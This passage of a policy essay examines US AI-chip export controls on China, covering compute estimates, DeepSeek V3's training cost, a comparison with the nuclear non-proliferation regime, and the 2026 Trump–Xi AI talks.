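ChinaTalk combined these sources into an estimate of all the AI computing power available to Chinese companies in early 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
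| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague worked backward from what Chinese models need for training and daily use, and reached nearly the same total. ChinaTalk still warns against treating the total as precise. The unit measures speed but not memory, so it undervalues Nvidia's H20, which is slow at training but good at running finished models. It may also overvalue Huawei's chips, which might not reach their advertised speed.

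On these figures, about half of China's computing power came from smuggling and rental. Under Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, smuggled chips would provide roughly a third of the computing power inside China. The controls therefore do not keep all advanced chips from Chinese companies.

The controls have still made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. China's total is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide, and Chinese companies would surely have bought more without the controls. Smuggled chips often cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, and Nvidia does not service them.

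### What DeepSeek spent on V3

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 started a public argument about whether a shortage of chips holds developers back. R1 was trained to reason at length before answering, and it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model. DeepSeek had built it on V3, a model it released a month earlier and had reportedly trained for under $6 million. On January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors questioned whether developers would need so many chips.

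The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the calculation behind the cost. The company counted the use of its 2,048 H800s in chip-hours, each being one chip running for one hour:

- main training: 2,664,000 chip-hours
- extending the length of text the model can handle: 119,000
- final training to follow instructions and reason: 5,000

The total is 2,788,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million. The main training would have taken about 54 days on the whole cluster.

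DeepSeek stated that its reported training cost covers only the final training run, not earlier research or experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, and it uses a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour instead of the cost of buying and housing the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the weaker versions made for China. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training for R1 cost $294,000 on 512 H800s, a figure with similar omissions.

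The saving was real all the same. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek V3's training compute was about a thirtieth of the threshold at which the Diffusion Framework would have controlled a closed model. A government that relied on that threshold to identify dangerous models would have missed V3.

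### Three readings of early 2025

DeepSeek's V3 was weak evidence that the controls had failed, because the company trained it on chips that had been legal to buy. They were legal because of a badly chosen limit in the 2022 rule, which BIS had already corrected by the time V3 was released. The model therefore showed little about what a Chinese company could do without good chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was among those who concluded that the controls had failed. He argued in May 2025 that they had lost his company much of the Chinese market and spurred its rivals there.

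Others thought the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, pointed out that many of V3's design choices make sense as ways around the H800's slow interconnect. DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could be sent to, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. It might not have done this with H100s. But efficiency helps every developer, and a company that can train a good model on 2,000 chips can usually train a better one on 20,000.

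In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign developers to get the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. V3 probably narrowed that difference.

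A third group held that the controls had not yet had time to work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older at a lower cost, roughly as the trend predicted. Amodei argued that companies spend such savings on better models, so demand for chips keeps rising. Systems smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips, perhaps by 2026 or 2027, and only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many.

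Huang and Amodei had opposing financial interests. Amodei at least made a prediction, which was that the shortage would hurt Chinese developers more as training runs grew.

### What happened next

The prediction has held up well for chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is obtaining high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. The United States has restricted this memory since December 2024. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States. It says Nvidia's best chips have five to eight times the performance of Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

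Even Huawei's past output relied heavily on foreign suppliers. In 2025, the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Some of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts as domestic therefore reflect earlier leaks in the export controls.

DeepSeek ran into the same limits. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips but had persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. In its report on V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs" (computing operations). When it released V4 in April 2026, it said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many customers it could serve with the larger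 version.

The gap between American and Chinese models has changed much less. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek estimated three to six months. In late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best Chinese models were some months behind.

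Amodei's own figure helps explain why a large shortage of chips can cause such a short delay. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, a company with a quarter of its rival's computing power can match the rival's model a year later, and a company with a tenth can match it in about 20 months. A seven-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage in computing power of just over two to one, far smaller than the difference between Huawei's output and Nvidia's.

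Chinese developers must therefore have had other help, including smuggled and rented chips and the H20s that Nvidia sold legally until April 2025. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of doing this with their models.

The evidence since 2025 fits the third reading best, though the effect is smaller than its supporters hoped. Chip shortages have slowed Chinese developers and limited how many people they can serve, but have not yet pushed them further behind in ability. No one knows how far behind they would be without smuggling and rented compute, because no leading Chinese developer has had to work under controls that blocked both.

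Even a lasting delay would do little for nonproliferation in the strict sense. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so once it reaches a given level of ability, anyone with enough hardware to run the model can have the same ability, including governments and groups that never bought chips for training.

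## Unilateral controls or a negotiated agreement

The United States can refuse to sell chips to DeepSeek, but only the Chinese government could stop the company from publishing its models. Anyone who wants to keep dangerous models from spreading therefore has to consider how the controls affect the chances of an agreement with China. Some supporters think the controls make an agreement unnecessary. Others hope to use them to reach one, while critics think they make one less likely. The history of nuclear weapons offers a test of these views, because the United States first tried to deny other countries the technology and later negotiated a bargain with them.

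### The nuclear bargain

In 1946 Congress stopped the government from sharing nuclear weapons secrets with any country, even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and Britain followed in 1952. President Eisenhower changed course in 1953 with Atoms for Peace, a program that offered other countries reactors and fuel if they accepted checks that these were used only for civilian purposes.

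The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned that exchange into a general rule. American and Soviet negotiators drafted much of it in the 1960s, while the United States and its allies were still withholding technology from the Soviet Union through CoCom. In 1974 India, which had stayed out of the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on common conditions for their sales, to close a gap in a bargain that many governments had already accepted.

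Pressure on individual buyers and sellers sometimes worked too. In 1976 the United States got South Korea to give up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. But South Korea, unlike China, relied on American troops for its defense.

The chip controls on China lack most of what made the treaty acceptable to its members:

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US chip controls on China |
|---|---|---|
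| Consent | States choose to join | The United States decides alone |
| Benefit to the restricted state | Access to civilian nuclear technology | None promised |
| Duty of states that have the capability | Work toward disarmament | None |
| Inspectors | An international agency | US officials and the sellers |

The missing benefit would be the hardest to supply. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and a weapon about 90 percent, so a supplier can provide fuel without providing weapons material. An H100 has no peaceful version, because the same chip can train a medical model or a model for hacking. Under a nuclear-style bargain for AI, suppliers would have to offer chips and monitor how buyers use them, or offer access to finished models instead. The Diffusion Framework came fairly close to the first option with its inspected data centers, but it did not extend that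 option to China.

The two systems also treat China differently. It is a recognised nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with an interest in keeping the number of such powers small, but it is the main target of the chip controls.

### Controls instead of a treaty

The argument for relying on controls starts with distrust between the United States and China. A data center that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves an online shop, and both countries' armed forces want some of the capabilities a treaty would forbid. If neither government can check on the other, a treaty restrains only the one that complies. Controls don't need China's cooperation, and the few countries that supply the chips and chipmaking machines can impose them quickly. BIS issued a general rule about six weeks after its first letters to Nvidia and AMD.

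The argument also assumes that even a temporary delay is worth having. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), Sullivan and Tal Feldman spelled out this condition in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. They asked whether AI would accelerate toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, or level off for a long time. They argued that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals will struggle to copy it quickly, so the United States should tighten controls at every layer of the supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

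It is much less clear what should happen after the delay. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power and smugglers keep finding buyers. It proposes adding controls on cloud services and on the use of finished models, but warns that separate national rules leave gaps between countries. Export controls also place no limit on American developers, and a model that escaped human control would be dangerous whichever country had trained it.

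Defenders of the controls can reply that better methods help whoever has the most chips, and that even controls that let some chips through make computing power scarcer in China. Secret violations of a treaty could do more damage than smuggling does now, because the side that complied would have stopped competing.

But distrust is a problem for controls as well. The US government does not know how many restricted chips are in China, and Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled total has a fivefold range. If officials could locate chips reliably, that would also weaken one of the main arguments that a treaty could not be verified.

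### Controls as a step toward a treaty

Some supporters of controls see this overlap as an opportunity. Tracking chips for export licenses would develop tools that inspectors could use later, and China might accept limits in exchange for better chips. The United States similarly attached its own inspections to its early Atoms for Peace reactor sales and later handed much of that work to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

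*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a detailed version of the argument about tracking. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes deterrence for great powers and is not a defense of the controls on China. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, usually by hacking it and in extreme cases by attacking data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

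*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes nonproliferation for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Because such actors are less predictable, the paper recommends limiting what they can do instead of relying on threats. A third part of the strategy, competitiveness, includes making more chips in the United States.

Hendrycks and colleagues would treat chips "like we treat enriched uranium" to keep them from rogue actors. A seller would apply for a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Trusted companies could be exempt if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would use data center visits and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. New firmware (low-level software that controls the hardware) could let a chip check its location by signal delay, as the Diffusion Framework had suggested for national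 operators. The firmware could also switch the chip off if someone had moved it without permission.

They suggest that guarding American chips this way may encourage China to guard its own. They compare this to the American interest in Russia keeping track of its nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Soviet weapons and uranium, because neither country would gain if terrorists got hold of them. This is a good argument for cooperation between rivals, since it requires only that they share a fear of third parties.

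It is a poor argument for denying chips to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state. Yet the paper's example of smuggling is a Singapore facility that reroutes chips to China. A Chinese official who read it could reasonably suspect that the tracking system was aimed at China. The paper also describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an effort to keep nuclear material from terrorists, but the treaty's obligations mainly concern which states may have nuclear weapons.

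A terrorist group would find it much easier to download a model than to assemble thousands of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think the public release of model weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. They suggest an international ban on releasing models with the skills of expert virologists. Such a ban would need China's agreement, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

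The paper dismisses a voluntary halt to AI development on the grounds that armed forces want the hazardous capabilities and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless". It objects mainly to promises that nobody can check or enforce, and it supports inspections to make deterrence more stable, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a facility is complying.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, tried to solve the verification problem in a draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations. Members would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster just small enough to escape registration would need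 about five years to reach the training limit:

16 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds

The draft would have banned DeepSeek's V3, which took more than three times the permitted number of operations to train. It is also stricter than the Diffusion Framework, which set its threshold for model weights a hundred times higher and did not forbid the training itself.

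Export controls could help with such an agreement, since a license records where a chip was supposed to go. They could also hinder it, because people who smuggled chips into China have more reason to hide them from a register than owners of legally bought chips do. An amnesty might persuade some holders of smuggled chips to register them. Chinese-made chips would be a separate problem, because American licensing records don't cover them.

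A more basic difficulty with exchanging chips for Chinese concessions is that the United States has leverage only if it is willing to sell. An official who wants to keep as large a lead as possible, as Sullivan did in 2022, will be reluctant to trade away the chips that provide it.

### Controls as an obstacle

Critics argue that the controls undermine any future agreement. The controls offer China nothing in return for restraint, they say, and push Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chip makers. Once those makers can supply the whole country, the United States can no longer offer chips in exchange for limits, and inspectors can no longer track the world's AI chips mainly by counting what leaves TSMC.

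Chinese officials reject the controls outright. On November 17, 2026, the day after the United States announced the rule on remote access, a foreign ministry spokesperson called such restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Both ministries complained that the United States was going against what the two sides had agreed.

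China can also withhold supplies. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in 2025 China responded to US tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. In September 2026 American officials were still trying to restore normal shipments.

Chinese officials are much more willing to talk about AI safety. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Its commerce ministry says China puts equal emphasis on development and security (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). These statements don't commit China to limit its own training runs or let anyone count its chips. China's known position is that it will discuss AI risks but does not accept American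 limits on its access to chips.

The critics' weakest claim is that the controls caused China's drive to make its own chips. Semiconductors were already a priority in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, and China would probably have kept trying to replace foreign chips even if Nvidia had remained free to sell everything. The critics can answer that government plans had not persuaded Chinese AI companies to give up Nvidia, and that the controls brought Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. The controls do seem to have increased demand for Huawei's chips, but restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines still hold back its output.

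If China becomes a large chip maker, it could also become an exporter. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A country that the United States refused could then turn to China, so any serious attempt to keep chips from rogue actors would have to include both suppliers. Nuclear exporters had the same problem, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union from the beginning and admitted China in 2004.

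The Cold War also shows that denying technology to a rival doesn't rule out agreement with it. The United States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while CoCom's export controls were in force. But both countries had built their own bombs by then, and neither needed the other's uranium. With AI, the United States is withholding the same equipment that a treaty would have to regulate. China may well refuse to discuss limits on its chips while it cannot buy the best ones.

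### What the United States received for the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and about the same processing speed, which is more than three times the limit BIS set in 2022. If controls are useful as leverage, the United States should have obtained something from China in return for a concession this large.

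The conditions applied mostly to the companies involved. According to Brookings, the United States would take 25 percent of the sale price and limit exports to China to half the volume sold to American customers. Sellers would have to check their customers to prevent military use. Some commentators considered the 25 percent charge an illegal fee for a license. China was not reported to have accepted any limit on AI development in return.

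Sullivan called the decision "nuts" and said the United States was giving away its advantage. His criticism follows from the view he set out with Feldman, because chips are most valuable if a breakthrough is near.

In February 2026, Brookings defended the sales, arguing that the breakthrough was not near. It said that progress seemed to have "hit a wall" and that the best models were becoming hard to tell apart. It also argued that strict controls would shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and that Chinese chipmakers would take their place. The Chinese company Zhipu had already built a competitive coding model using only domestic chips.

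AI has advanced very quickly since then, so the main premise of that defense no longer holds. The Brookings commentary's reasoning now supports strict controls more strongly than it did in February. The commercial argument depends on Chinese buyers rather than on a slowdown in AI progress.

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, and that there was "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He also thought the Chinese were probably many years behind.

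China's low demand for the H200 weakens arguments on more than one side of the debate. China has little reason to make concessions in exchange for chips it is not ordering. Looser controls also seem less likely to end China's pursuit of its own chips, though Chinese buyers may have learned from the earlier restrictions not to depend on American suppliers. Chinese companies have gone to some trouble to rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips abroad, so the United States may still have leverage with chips better than the H200, but it has not tried to trade them for concessions.

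### The agreements of 2026

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at several meetings in 2026. In Washington in September, they established a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

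Before the next meeting, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Comparing methods could make both countries' models safer. But learning a better test does not oblige a government to hold back a model that fails it, and an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

The United States announced its new chip restrictions on November 16, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi favored "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

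The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding: humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The second promise is narrower, because an army could keep it and still let AI systems choose smaller targets. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions.

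In November 2024, while the chip controls were in force, Biden and Xi reached a narrow agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Critics therefore go too far if they say that the controls prevent any agreement on AI.

The evidence that the controls gave the United States leverage is no better. None of the published terms from 2026 limits how powerful a model either country may train, and none mentions AI chips. The understanding on military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI once it is built, so each government could agree to it without giving up any computing power. Neither is known to have received chips or relief from controls in exchange. The controls may have made China more willing to talk, but Chinese officials already had their own reasons to worry about accidents and war.

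Trump and Xi left their dispute over chips and export controls unresolved in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.
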